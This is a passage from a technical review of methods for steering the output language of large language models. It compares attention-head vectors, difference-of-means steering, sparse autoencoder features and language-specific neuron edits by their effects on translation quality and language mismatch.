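In translation into English, the pattern was the opposite. Disabling translation heads did the most damage, while disabling language heads lowered quality more slowly. The output stayed in English in both cases. The researchers attribute this to the models' mostly English training data, which makes English the default that language heads must override. This fits the error rates in LLaMA2-7B, where nearly all the language mismatch occurred in translation out of English. It also suggests that edits aimed at the output language would do little to improve translation into English.

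*Focusing on Language* (2025) also identifies attention heads that are specific to individual languages, and finds that disabling them harms a model's text prediction much more than disabling random heads does. When a prompt contained two passages in different languages, models tended to rely on the one nearer the question, but strengthening or disabling the relevant heads could shift their attention to the other. The language heads in *Translation Heads*, by contrast, are largely the same for every target language and produce a different output for each.

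### Does this explain the earlier vector's side effects?

*Translation Heads* also applied its method to LLaMA2-7B, the model that Wang and colleagues edited. Three of Wang and colleagues' top five heads are among the five strongest translation heads it found for English to Chinese. This overlap is unsurprising because Wang and colleagues' mismatched prompts kept the target language intact. It also supports the view that their published list has its layer and head labels swapped, since *Translation Heads* gives the number pairs in the same order and writes the layer first.

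*Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), which studied single words, also traced translation to a sparse set of components, though it found different heads in the same model. *Translation Heads* classifies four of that paper's top five heads as language heads, but it reports that the strongest of the four had almost no effect in its own test, which leaves three. Neither group includes another set of heads involved in translation, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Token Alignment Heads*. These heads map words in the source to their counterparts in the target language.

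If the earlier vector mostly carried a signal to translate, the prompts may explain why it corrected the output language so well. They ended with a label such as "German:", which already named the target language. Some of the wrong-language outputs may have been failures to translate at all, such as an English paraphrase of the English source. A push to translate would be enough to correct these, because the label would determine the language. Without a label in the prompt, the same kind of push can produce Chinese.

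The damage could have a similar cause. LLaMA2-7B was already translating nearly every sentence into English, so the vector added more of a signal that was already present. The ablations suggest that translation into English depends most on the translation heads, and BLEU fell by about a third in that direction. Larger sets of heads also need less strength, which makes it more plausible that the 32-head vector was too strong.

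This explanation is an inference from the classification of three heads out of twelve. The average output of a translation head can also still contain information about the language, which weakens the explanation. Extra strength is also not always harmful, since values up to 3 worked in the newer models, though under a prompt with no instruction. A direct test would build one vector from LLaMA2-7B's language heads and another from its translation heads, add each under the original prompt, and compare both the mismatch rate and the quality of the sentences that were already in the right language.

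### Using a vector from one direction in another

If translation heads encode only that the output should mean the same as the source, the vector they produce should not depend much on the language pair. In a test on Gemma-3 12B, the language vector for one translation direction was combined with the translation vector from another. The language vector determined the output language, and translation quality hardly depended on which direction the translation vector came from. The main exception was Wolof, which models write poorly. Translation vectors from different directions also generally had a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated). It fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some directions involving languages with little training data.

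Converting the vectors into token probabilities supports the same conclusion. In Gemma-3 4B, the top tokens for the English-to-French language vector included "French" and "Quebec", and those for Swahili included "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The translation vectors produced a mix of words from many languages. The contrast was not always this clear. In Gemma-3 12B, the language vector for Swahili produced mostly Indonesian and Japanese fragments.

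*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* reached a similar result without separating the heads. For Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya, the researchers built ordinary function vectors from English words paired with their translations in one language: Spanish, German or French. They then took 120 other English words and recorded how each vector changed the rank of the correct translation in ten languages:

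Δrank = rank without the vector − rank with the vector

If the Italian word "miele" moved from 500th place to 20th among the possible next tokens, Δrank would be 480. On average, vectors from a single direction raised the correct word in all ten languages. The largest gains were in Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, where the correct words had started lowest. For "honey", the tokens that gained most in Tiny Aya included Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Italian and Korean words for it. Depending on the model, six to eight of the ten heads behind each vector were the same for all three directions.

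The researchers also removed the vector's direction from the hidden state h. With u as the vector scaled to length 1, the edit is

h(new) = h − (h · u)u

For example, if h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), removing the component of h along u gives (0, 4). This removal lowered the rank of correct translations in many languages but barely affected other abilities. Accuracy on eleven benchmarks usually changed by a percentage point or less. The largest change was a three-point fall for Gemma-2-2B on yes-or-no reading questions. Vectors from the base models also worked in their chat-trained versions, though less strongly.

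This generality is a weakness for correcting the output language. A vector that raises the probability of the French, Russian and Korean words for honey promotes translation, but it does not determine which of those languages the model uses.

### From words to sentences

The same study tested its vectors on 150 English sentences from FLORES-200 without specifying a target language. GPT-4o identified the language of each output, and the researchers used XCOMET, a metric in the COMET family, to score the output against the reference translation in that language. Many outputs scored high, but the steered models produced more low-scoring outputs than the same models did with a plain instruction, so the effect only partly carried over from words to sentences.

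By contrast, most BLEU scores were near the bottom of the scale. The researchers attribute this to BLEU's reliance on matching wording, particularly when the target language isn't fixed in advance. That is plausible, and steering cannot be the whole cause, because BLEU was also low for the instructed model. Scoring each sentence separately instead of pooling counts across sentences probably adds to the gap.

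The scoring method also limits the result, because an output in any language could score well. The experiment therefore measures whether the model translated, but a user who wanted German could still have received Spanish. A copy of the English source would match the English reference perfectly unless the evaluation excluded it, though the low BLEU scores suggest that such copies were rare.

### Word order comes before language

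Languages also differ in word order, and a vector that changes the output language could leave the old order in place. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examined at which layers models determine the language and the word order. In one experiment, Llama 3 8B was about to translate "green car" into French, where the noun comes first. The researchers replaced its hidden state at one layer with the state from a prompt that asked for "red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first. The replacement could carry over only what the model had computed by that layer, and the later layers filled in the rest from the original prompt.

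| Replacement made at | Likeliest next word | Taken from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | voiture (French, "car") | Nothing |
| Layer 14 | verte (French, "green") | Word order |
| Layer 17 | groene (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| Layer 19 | rode (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and content |

The result at layer 17 is relevant to steering because the language changed while the meaning, "green", stayed the same. The same sequence appeared in eight of the nine combinations of three models and three sets of phrases. In the ninth, Llama 3 settled word order and language at the same layer.

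The evidence for a separate word-order stage is weaker than the evidence for separating language from content. Averaged over language pairs, the replacements raised the probability of words that differed only in order by at most 0.10, and by almost nothing in the small model mGPT. The phrases were also short and artificial. In a check on 27 natural sentences, Llama 3 again showed no gap between the two stages.

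If the sequence does hold for ordinary sentences, the layer at which an edit acts will matter. A vector that changed the language only after the model had fixed the word order might produce words in the right language but the wrong order. Such output would pass a language identifier and still be a poor translation.

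## Can the output language be steered with average activations or sparse features?

Finding language heads takes corrupted prompts and many runs of the model. A cheaper method ignores the heads and relies on the fact that hidden states for German text differ, on average, from those for English text. The difference between the two averages at a given layer serves as the steering vector:

Δ = (mean hidden state on target-language text) − (mean hidden state on source-language text)

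h(new) = h + α × Δ / |Δ|

Here |Δ| is the length of Δ. Dividing by it gives a vector of length 1, so α alone sets the strength.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with a mean of (1, 1) on English text and (4, 5) on German text. Then Δ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the scaled vector is (0.6, 0.8). With α = 1, a hidden state of (2, 1) becomes (2.6, 1.8), which is closer to the German mean.

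This simple vector does surprisingly well. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared ways of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 70 open questions in a chosen language, with questions and answers in 32 languages. The score combines the share of answers in the right language, F, with a relevance rating from another model, R:

S = 2FR / (F + R)

If 95% of answers are in the right language but their relevance is only 0.5, S is 0.66. At each method's best settings, the difference of means averaged 84.5 out of 100, compared with 80.1 for edits to language-specific neurons and 48.6 for a vector taken from a trained language classifier. The difference of means scored above 90 in 19 languages but only 32.9 in Georgian and 15.6 in Maltese. A written instruction to answer in the target language scored 80.3 and 68.7 in those languages, so the model could write both, and the low scores came from the vector.

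### ReCoVeR

Averages over unrelated texts also pick up differences in subject matter. If the German sample is mostly news and the English sample is mostly shopping pages, Δ will contain some of that difference too. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, avoid this by using the parallel sentences in FLORES-200. For each language and layer, they average the hidden states of all tokens except the first, which gives v. They then average v over all the languages to get a content vector c, and subtract it:

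r = v − c

Each language is thus measured against the average of all the languages, not against a single reference language. An earlier method, LSI (language steering at inference), was designed to stop models from switching to their dominant language, usually English, so it helps little when a model wrongly answers a French prompt in French.

If the prompt and the answer should be in the same language, ReCoVeR adds r, scaled to length α. If they should be in different languages, it pushes towards the target and away from the source:

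h(new) = h + α × (r(target) − r(source)) / |r(target) − r(source)|

To continue the example, suppose French has a mean of (1, 3). The content vector is then (2, 3), r is (2, 2) for German and (−1, −2) for English, and the difference between them is (3, 4), as before. The content vector always cancels out, so when the two languages differ, ReCoVeR's vector is the difference between their means on parallel text. Adding another language requires only that language's average.

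ReCoVeR makes this change at every layer and for every token except the first. In most settings it then rescales the new hidden state to its original length, which would turn (2.6, 1.8) into about (1.84, 1.27). Sterz and colleagues chose α using 600 separate prompts and rejected values that produced unreadable text, such as one word repeated over and over. For answers in a different language from the prompt, they chose 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 2 for Gemma 2 2B, so a strength that suits one model may be wrong for another.

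The learned variant, ReCoVeR+, adds a trained correction:

h(new) = h(steered) + W[h; r(target); r(source)]

The brackets join the three vectors end to end. W is a matrix trained on 4,400 prompts and answers that GPT-4o had translated into a mixture of 18 languages. Because the correction depends on h, it can differ from token to token, unlike a fixed vector.

The table gives results for questions that asked for an answer in a different language. The first three rows show average line-level pass rates for English prompts from the Language Confusion Benchmark. The other rows show the pass rate, then the percentage of correct answers, for prompts in seven non-English languages from MultiQ, a set of simple factual questions.

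| Model | Unedited | LSI | Language neurons | ReCoVeR | ReCoVeR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English prompts | 91.0 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English prompts | 92.3 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.2 | 97.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, English prompts | 81.8 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 94.5 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other prompts | 33.1, 16.6 | 33.4, 13.8 | not tested | 93.7, 25.4 | 91.4, 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, other prompts | 58.0, 27.8 | 53.4, 23.8 | not tested | 88.1, 32.1 | 90.9, 32.3 |
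| Gemma 2 2B, other prompts | 35.7, 17.9 | 41.0, 14.3 | not tested | 76.1, 27.4 | 83.0, 29.4 |

ReCoVeR helps most when the prompt is not in English, where the unedited models do very badly. Accuracy also rises, but part of that is automatic, because an answer counts as correct only if it is in the requested language. Dividing accuracy by the pass rate suggests that about half of the unedited Llama's right-language answers were correct, compared with 27% under ReCoVeR and 44% under ReCoVeR+. These lower shares don't prove that the method makes answers worse, since the extra right-language answers may be to harder questions. The shares are also rough, because accuracy exceeds the pass rate for a few languages, so the two figures can't come from exactly the same count.

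Questions that should be answered in the language they are asked in are a fairer test of side effects, because the models already use the right language more than 90% of the time. On such questions, LSI cut Llama's accuracy from 64.4% to 52.8%. ReCoVeR cut it to 61.3%, but hardly changed Gemma's accuracy and slightly raised Qwen's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama's accuracy moved by at most 0.4 points in five languages, though multiple-choice accuracy is a weak measure of writing quality. The plain vector changed the same-language pass rate on the Language Confusion Benchmark by less than a point in every model. Only ReCoVeR+ produced a large gain, from 88.4% to 98.1% in Gemma.

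### Steering a single feature

The vectors above change every number in the hidden state. A sparse autoencoder makes narrower edits possible. It is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that breaks a hidden state x into a long list of feature activations f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each feature has a fixed direction d. For Gemma-2-9B, a hidden state of 3,584 numbers becomes a list of 16,384 features. These features tend to be easier to interpret than individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Some features are active mainly on text in one language.

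Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, looked for such features with 1,000 English sentences per language and their translations into Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French. They subtracted each feature's mean activation on English from its mean on the target language, and kept the three features with the largest differences. They then tried these one at a time, at one layer:

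h(new) = h + Δⱼdⱼ

where Δⱼ is the difference for feature j. This is again a difference of means, reduced to a single feature.

In the test, Gemma-2-9B continued 500 English openings, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because", for up to 50 tokens each. The researchers checked the meaning by measuring each continuation's similarity to its prompt with LaBSE, a model that turns sentences in many languages into comparable vectors. Continuations in the wrong language scored zero.

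| Measure | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations in the target language | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| Similarity to the prompt | 0.509 | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.395 |

The success rate in the paper's table is slightly higher than the "up to 90%" given in its abstract. The results are somewhat optimistic because they are for the best of the three features.

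Chou and colleagues conclude that steering can preserve meaning, because two unsteered English continuations of the same prompt had a similarity of 0.456. This is weak evidence because the baseline compares two continuations with each other, while the steered scores compare a continuation with its prompt. An open-ended prompt also has no single correct continuation. One published Spanish continuation says that artificial intelligence matters because it is the intelligence that humans have, and that no other animal can have it. The passage is fluent and roughly on topic, so it could score well on both measures.

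### Adding the vector only where it is needed

A vector added to every token also changes tokens that needed no change. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, use language features as a switch to prevent this. They ranked each feature by its mean activation on one language minus its mean on the other nine in their sample. Removing the top two features for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on the others. The steering rule uses the same two features:

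h(new) = h + v, if the top two features of the source language are active

h(new) = h, otherwise

The task was to continue a text in a different language. Deng and colleagues compared an ordinary vector at one layer with the switched version at three consecutive layers, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They also measured the cross-entropy loss on text in other languages, which is higher when the model predicts that text less well. Across nine languages and three models, the switched version had a higher success rate in 21 of 27 cases and a lower loss in 25. For Spanish in Gemma 2 9B, it raised the success rate from 82.2% to 96.2% and cut the loss from 4.1 to 3.4, meaning the model typically gave the correct next token roughly twice the probability. But for Chinese in Gemma 2 2B, it lowered the success rate from 84.7% to 71.9%.

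This comparison changes both the switch and the number of layers, so it can't separate their effects. A second task, making the model misidentify the language of a text, does separate them. The switched vector worked better as the researchers added it at more layers, while the ordinary one worked less well. ReCoVeR steers every layer without this problem, perhaps because it controls the size of each change, whereas Deng and colleagues add the full difference between the averages.

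A switch could suit translation. When a model translates from English into German, its English features should be mostly inactive while it writes German, so the edit would leave correct output alone. The edit would still change the hidden states of the English source sentence, which the model has to read accurately. Deng and colleagues did not test translation, so this is a guess.

Finding language features usually requires parallel text, which is scarce for many languages. *LangFIR* (2026) finds them with text in one language only.

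### What the tests leave unknown about translation

All of these experiments used automatic language identification, and none scored steered translations with BLEU or COMET. Sterz and colleagues did use COMET-Kiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, but only to check the translated training data for ReCoVeR+. The other measures were question answering, relevance ratings, sentence similarity and prediction loss. None of these measures would reliably detect a dropped clause or a changed name in a steered translation.

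In one example from ReCoVeR, Llama 3.1 was asked in German for the star nearest to Earth and told to answer in French. It answered in German, naming Proxima Centauri. With ReCoVeR, it answered in clumsy French, naming the Sun. The change improved the answer, because the Sun is correct, but replacing one star with another in a translation would be a serious error.

Similarity scores can fail to reflect a change of language. When Sterz and colleagues had Llama summarize Spanish articles in French, ReCoVeR raised the share of summaries in French from 0% to 100%. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a summary with that of a reference, stayed at 0.69. ROUGE-L, which counts shared wording, rose from 0.13 to 0.16.

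*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) measures the quality of steered translations with COMET and SpBLEU, a variant of BLEU. It tests vectors built from sparse autoencoder features on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using one part of FLORES-200 to build the vectors and another for scoring. In the main test, the prompt asks for a translation into the language it is written in, and the vector steers the output into a different language. The researchers ran this test for every pairing of 20 languages.

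They mainly studied the autoencoder's training data. In Gemma, autoencoders trained on 21 languages beat English-only ones on language accuracy and on both translation scores. The gains were smaller in Llama. Existing public autoencoders for Llama barely separated languages and gave negligible improvements. A similar weakness might explain why taking the difference of means among autoencoder features scored only 42.3 in *CLaS-Bench*, half the score from taking it directly between hidden states.

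However, the main results are differences from the public autoencoders' scores, so they rank the autoencoders but don't show whether a steered translation is as good as an ordinary one. The main test also uses the vector to override the prompt, whereas correcting a language mismatch means reinforcing the prompt.

### Which layers work

Schut and colleagues combined a vector for the output language with one for a topic, and found that steering succeeded at only 20% to 40% of layers on average. They counted steering as successful if the output contained the topic word and was not stuttering or incoherent, which is much easier to achieve than a good translation.

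The best layers to steer depend on both the model and the method. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with single features preserved meaning in Spanish and French best in layers 29 to 36 of 42, and had little effect in early layers. When Sterz and colleagues removed ReCoVeR from one layer of Qwen2.5 at a time, layers 1 and 2 mattered most, followed by layers 22 to 27. The strength needed also varied by layer in *CLaS-Bench*, where early layers responded to weak vectors and later ones needed strong ones. Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, found similar differences when they moved hidden states towards English to raise accuracy on non-English tasks. Early layers worked best in Aya 23, while Llama 2 also benefited from changes to its middle layers.

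*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that steering often produced degenerate text at some of the layers where it appeared to yield the most target-language output, such as layer 24 in its Qwen model and layer 16 in its Llama model. It recommends weak vectors at safer layers, such as layer 18 in Qwen and layer 5 in Llama, and checks the output for repetition and meaning as well as language.

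*Multilingual Steering by Design* tries to predict good layers before any steering. At each layer, it computes how strongly the vectors for different languages correlate with one another, and takes the eigenvalues λ of the resulting table of correlations:

shared structure = largest λ / sum of all λ

separability = 1 − shared structure

The rule picks layers where the two are equal, on the reasoning that the model needs common structure to write well and distinct structure to tell languages apart. It selected layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B and layers 13 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, which were also among the best when the vector had to override the prompt. When the vector and the prompt agreed on the language, as they would in correcting a mismatch, COMET scores instead kept improving towards the last layers in Llama, while Gemma did better with earlier ones.

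## Can editing a few neurons correct the output language?

A steering vector changes most or all of the numbers in a hidden state, so editing neurons could be more precise. LLaMA2-7B has about 352,000 neurons, 11,008 in each layer. If a few of them determine the output language, editing only those might correct it without changing the rest of the translation.

The hard part is finding the neurons to edit. Researchers have looked for neurons that make a correct translation more likely, neurons that are active mainly in one language, and neurons that push a model towards the wrong language at the point where the output goes wrong.

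### Neurons that support a correct translation

Wang and colleagues took the first approach, using integrated gradients. Let f(x) be the probability of the correct next token when one neuron has activation x and everything else stays the same. If the neuron's actual activation is m, its score is

score = m × ∫₀¹ f′(αm) dα = f(m) − f(0)

The integral adds up the slope of f as the activation grows from zero to m. For a single neuron, this equals the difference the neuron makes to the correct token's probability. If that probability is 0.26 with the neuron at its usual activation and 0.20 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.06.

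The researchers picked a random token from each of 2,000 correct translations, gave the model the prompt and the translation up to that token, and approximated the integral in 20 steps. They averaged the scores, kept the five highest-scoring neurons, and doubled the activations of those five during translation. With no example in the prompt, the results were as follows:

| Direction | Outputs in the wrong language | Change | BLEU |
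|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 252 → 224 of 557 | −11.1% | 12.6 → 12.8 |
| English to Chinese | 678 → 642 of 2,074 | −5.3% | 16.3 → 16.9 |
| Chinese to English | 96 → 78 of 1,976 | −18.7% | 17.1 → 16.4 or 17.9 |
| German to English | 12 → 13 of 549 | +8.2% | No change |

The 8% increase amounts to a single sentence. The change in BLEU for Chinese to English is uncertain because the paper gives it as −4.28% in one table and +4.28% in another. Either way, the edit didn't help or hurt much. The best translation vector in the same study left 35 German outputs in the wrong language, compared with 224 for the neuron edit. When the prompt included an example, doubling the neurons lowered BLEU by 0.35% to 4.3%.

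The result was no better in the larger LLaMA2-13B, where the change in mismatch ranged from −5.3% to +1.9%. The researchers also tried keeping only neurons that ranked in the top 100 for every translation direction, as they had done with attention heads, but this moved the range only slightly, to between −8.6% and +1.3%.

The scoring method may explain why editing the neurons had so little effect. Most random tokens come from the middle of a sentence, where the earlier words have already established the language. A neuron that helps the model find the right German noun after five German words would score well, but it would not help the model start in German. *Translation Heads* avoided this problem by measuring at the position where hiding the target language changed the prediction most. The score also covers activations only from zero to m, while the edit raises them to 2m, and the probability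 may not keep rising beyond m.

Integrated gradients may also be a weak way to rank neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with RelP, a newer method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it computes gradients. The comparison tested how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. RelP found better sets of neurons in almost every setting, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's behavior on this task.

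Changing even one neuron can have a large effect on some tasks. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Scaling one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Editing five neurons can therefore be enough to affect a model's output, though these results are about grammar and geography, not output language.

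### Neurons that respond to one language

The second approach ignores translation and asks which neurons are active in which language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran models on Wikipedia text, 100 million tokens per language, and recorded the share of tokens for which each neuron's activation was above zero. If pₖ is that share for language k, they computed

qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

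LAPE = −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + … + qₙ log qₙ)

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. It is low when a neuron is active mostly in one or two languages and high when it is about equally active in all of them. Here are three invented neurons, with natural logarithms:

| Neuron | Active on German, English, French tokens | q | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 54%, 3%, 3% | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |
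| Unselective | 54%, 60%, 66% | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 | 1.10 |
| Selective but rarely active | 0.54%, 0.03%, 0.03% | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |

The third neuron gets the same score as the first although it is almost never active. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues also required each neuron to be active often in at least one language, which for LLaMA-2 70B meant on more than 51.5% of tokens. They then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

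In LLaMA-2 70B this left about 23,000 neurons. English had 836, and each of the other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154, which is far more than five but only about a quarter of one percent of the model's 2.29 million neurons. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer because it dominates the training data.

Setting these neurons to zero showed that the model relies on them. GPT-4 rated the model's Chinese answers 4.30 out of 10 on average before the edit, 2.46 without the Chinese neurons, and 4.18 without a random set of neurons. However, the neurons were not fully separated by language. The average rating for French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50 without the French neurons, and to 2.57 without the Spanish ones.

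To correct wrong-language answers, the researchers instead raised the activations of a language's neurons to their average on text in that language. They tested this on open-ended questions that the model should have answered in the language of the question.

| Language | Answers in the right language | GPT-4 rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% → 99% | 4.30 → 4.57 |
| French | 73% → 90% | 4.19 → 4.35 |
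| Spanish | 81% → 93% | 3.51 → 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 60% → 97% | 3.70 → 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 40% → 99% | 4.16 → 4.28 |
| Japanese | 79% → 100% | 2.86 → 2.91 |

This is a much larger correction than Wang and colleagues got from their five neurons, but the ratings are weak evidence about quality. In Indonesian, the share of answers in the right language more than doubled, while the rating rose by only 0.12. Either GPT-4 hardly penalized answers in the wrong language, or the corrected answers were worse in other ways. Tang and colleagues also generated text with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens and could have prevented loops that the edit would otherwise cause.

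In one example, the researchers turned off the Spanish neurons and raised the activation of the Chinese ones to get a Chinese answer to a Spanish question about time management. The answer was fluent, but its first word was the English "Time". A language identifier would probably classify the whole answer as Chinese.

### What language neurons do to translations

Two 2025 studies applied LAPE to newer models and measured translation quality. The first, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025), covered 18 languages and six models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3 families. The researchers averaged each neuron's activation over each sentence in a sample of the neuron's language, then fixed the neuron at the highest of those averages.

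They report that this steered models towards the target language more than 90% of the time on average. However, their measure counts an edit as successful if it raises this quantity by any amount:

δ = log P(answer in the target language) − log P(answer in the source language)

An edit that raises the probability of the target-language answer from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as a success, even if the source-language answer stays at 60% and the model will still almost always answer in the source language. The measure is so lenient that even setting the target language's neurons to zero succeeded about 41% of the time in the published results for Indonesian prompts.

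The translation scores are more informative. Rahmanisa and colleagues had models translate FLORES-200 sentences from English using two prompts, one that named the target language and one that asked only for a translation "into the target language". The table shows BLEU before and after the edit for four of the 96 combinations of model and language.

| Model and target language | Language named | Language not named |
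|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 30.5 → 29.1 | 0.3 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Indonesian | 21.3 → 23.4 | 1.1 → 25.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Portuguese | 44.8 → 43.0 | 0.4 → 12.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, French | 41.9 → 37.7 | 0.6 → 4.5 |

When the prompt did not name the output language, editing the neurons often made the model use the intended one, though much less reliably in Gemma 2 9B than in the other two models shown. When the prompt did name it, the edit lowered BLEU in 66 of the 96 combinations, mostly by less than a point. This second case is closer to correcting a model that responds in the wrong language. The study does not report how often these translations were in the wrong language, so an edit could have corrected some outputs and damaged others without much change in BLEU.

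Fixing a neuron at a set value erases any differences in its activation from one token to the next. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, added to the activation instead:

replacement: m(new) = b

addition: m(new) = m + b

Here b is the neuron's average activation on text in the target language. If b is 1.2 and the neuron's activations on two tokens are 0.1 and 0.5, replacing them with b gives 1.2 both times, while adding b gives 1.3 and 1.7.

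The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages and tried to make it answer each one in the other 20 languages. The next table shows how often they succeeded with the largest set of neurons they tried for each language (for example, 1,786 neurons for French and 5,687 for Tibetan).

| Edit | Target language raised | Target raised, source language suppressed |
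|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Difference of means | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Addition | 43.3% | 55.4% |

Addition worked best here, but it still failed almost half the time. The test had only six questions, many with very short answers, so the language identifier may have made more mistakes than usual. In *CLaS-Bench*, the difference of means did better than language neurons, so the ranking seems to depend on the test.

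Suppressing a language does not determine which one replaces it. When Gurgurov and colleagues turned off the English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. When they also turned off the French neurons, most of the answers that changed language were in Russian. An edit that only blocks the wrong language therefore needs something else, such as a clear prompt, to direct the model to the right one.

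In the translation tests, the prompt named both languages, and the researchers raised the activations of only the target language's neurons. They report BLEU gains of up to 10%, but they chart only the changes in score and give no mismatch rates. Related languages often benefited from each other's neurons, and some European languages improved even with the neurons for Chinese or Tibetan. Raising Chinese neurons seems unlikely to help a model write Italian, so at least part of the gain probably has another cause.

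LAPE also has a basic weakness, which is that a neuron can be active in German without causing the model to write German. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) add a test of cause and effect in a method called Neural FOXP2. They increase one unit at a time and measure the change in

ΔM = P(target-language tokens) − P(English tokens)

over the first three tokens of the output. A unit must both respond to the target language and raise ΔM. The name "language neurons" is misleading here, because the units are features from an autoencoder that the researchers trained on the model's hidden states. Their tests cover only LLaMA-3 8B, with Hindi and Spanish as the target languages. The measure is also less clear for Spanish than for Hindi, since Spanish and English share an alphabet and many word fragments.

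Saha and colleagues report improvements in translation and three other tasks, but they aim to make Hindi or Spanish the model's default language when the prompt doesn't specify one. Permanently biasing the model towards Hindi could make it more likely to fail when asked for French.

### Neurons that push towards the wrong language

Nie and colleagues call the first token in an unintended language the confusion point. Replacing just that token with the one predicted by a related multilingual-tuned model had prevented many language errors in Llama3-8B, so they looked for the neurons that contributed most to the wrong token.

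A neuron's importance is the amount by which its output raises the log probability of the token w at the confusion point:

importance = log P(w | h + A + mv) − log P(w | h + A)

As before, A comes from the attention heads and mv is the neuron's contribution. Applying the logit lens at that layer gives the probabilities. If adding mv raises the probability of an English word from 0.10 to 0.20, the importance is log 2, or about 0.69.

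The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers, where the switch from English had failed. The scoring method may partly explain this, because it ignores any effect an early neuron has through later layers. Two studies that did not use this score suggest that the method is not the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons at both ends of LLaMA-2 70B, with very few in the middle, while Gurgurov and colleagues found them mainly in layers 17 to 28 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

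Nie and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 100 neurons from the model's roughly 459,000:

- Frequency: the neurons that most often ranked among the 300 most important for an error.
- Total importance: the neurons with the highest sum of scores over all errors in a language.
- Comparison: the neurons whose importance fell most in the tuned sister model, given the same input.

The comparison is meant to avoid editing neurons that are useful in both models. Suppose neuron A raises the probability of the wrong word from 0.10 to 0.30 in both models, scoring 1.10 in each. Neuron B raises it from 0.10 to 0.20 in the original model but only to 0.11 in the sister model, scoring 0.69 and 0.10. A ranks higher by total importance, but the comparison ranks B higher because B's score is 0.59 lower in the sister model and A's is unchanged.

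The edit sets the chosen neurons to zero for the whole response. The test was the monolingual part of the Language Confusion Benchmark. The scores below are line-level accuracy, the share of all lines in the right language.

| Language | Unedited | Frequency | Total importance | Comparison | Tuned sister model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23.0% | 22.3% | 40.3% | 80.8% | 100.0% |
| Russian | 28.2% | 27.7% | 50.3% | 89.4% | 100.0% |
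| Chinese | 24.0% | 22.1% | 80.6% | 89.4% | 93.8% |
| Turkish | 37.6% | 36.5% | 67.6% | 57.3% | 96.9% |
| Japanese | 17.4% | 19.3% | 53.5% | 50.0% | 95.8% |
| Korean | 23.5% | 23.1% | 33.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Average of 14 languages | 35.7% | 35.8% | 67.1% | 77.8% | 97.9% |

Turning off 100 neurons more than doubled average accuracy when they were well chosen, but turning off neurons chosen by frequency made almost no difference. Accuracy in Japanese and Korean stayed low with every method. In both languages, replacing the token at the confusion point worked better than turning off neurons, reaching 55.3% accuracy in Japanese and 48.6% in Korean.

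In Nie and colleagues' results, the average scores of the edited model and its multilingually tuned sister model differ by 20 points. Only Portuguese, Chinese and Italian came within five points of the sister model. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the edit is on par with multilingual tuning for most languages.

The best method also needs that sister model to have been trained already, and anyone who has it could use it directly and get 97.9% accuracy. One argument for the edit is that the sister model sometimes added HTML tags and other formatting, presumably picked up from its training data, while the edited model's answers were clean. That evidence comes from a few selected examples. For a model with no tuned version, total importance is the more useful method, and it achieved about three quarters of the improvement.

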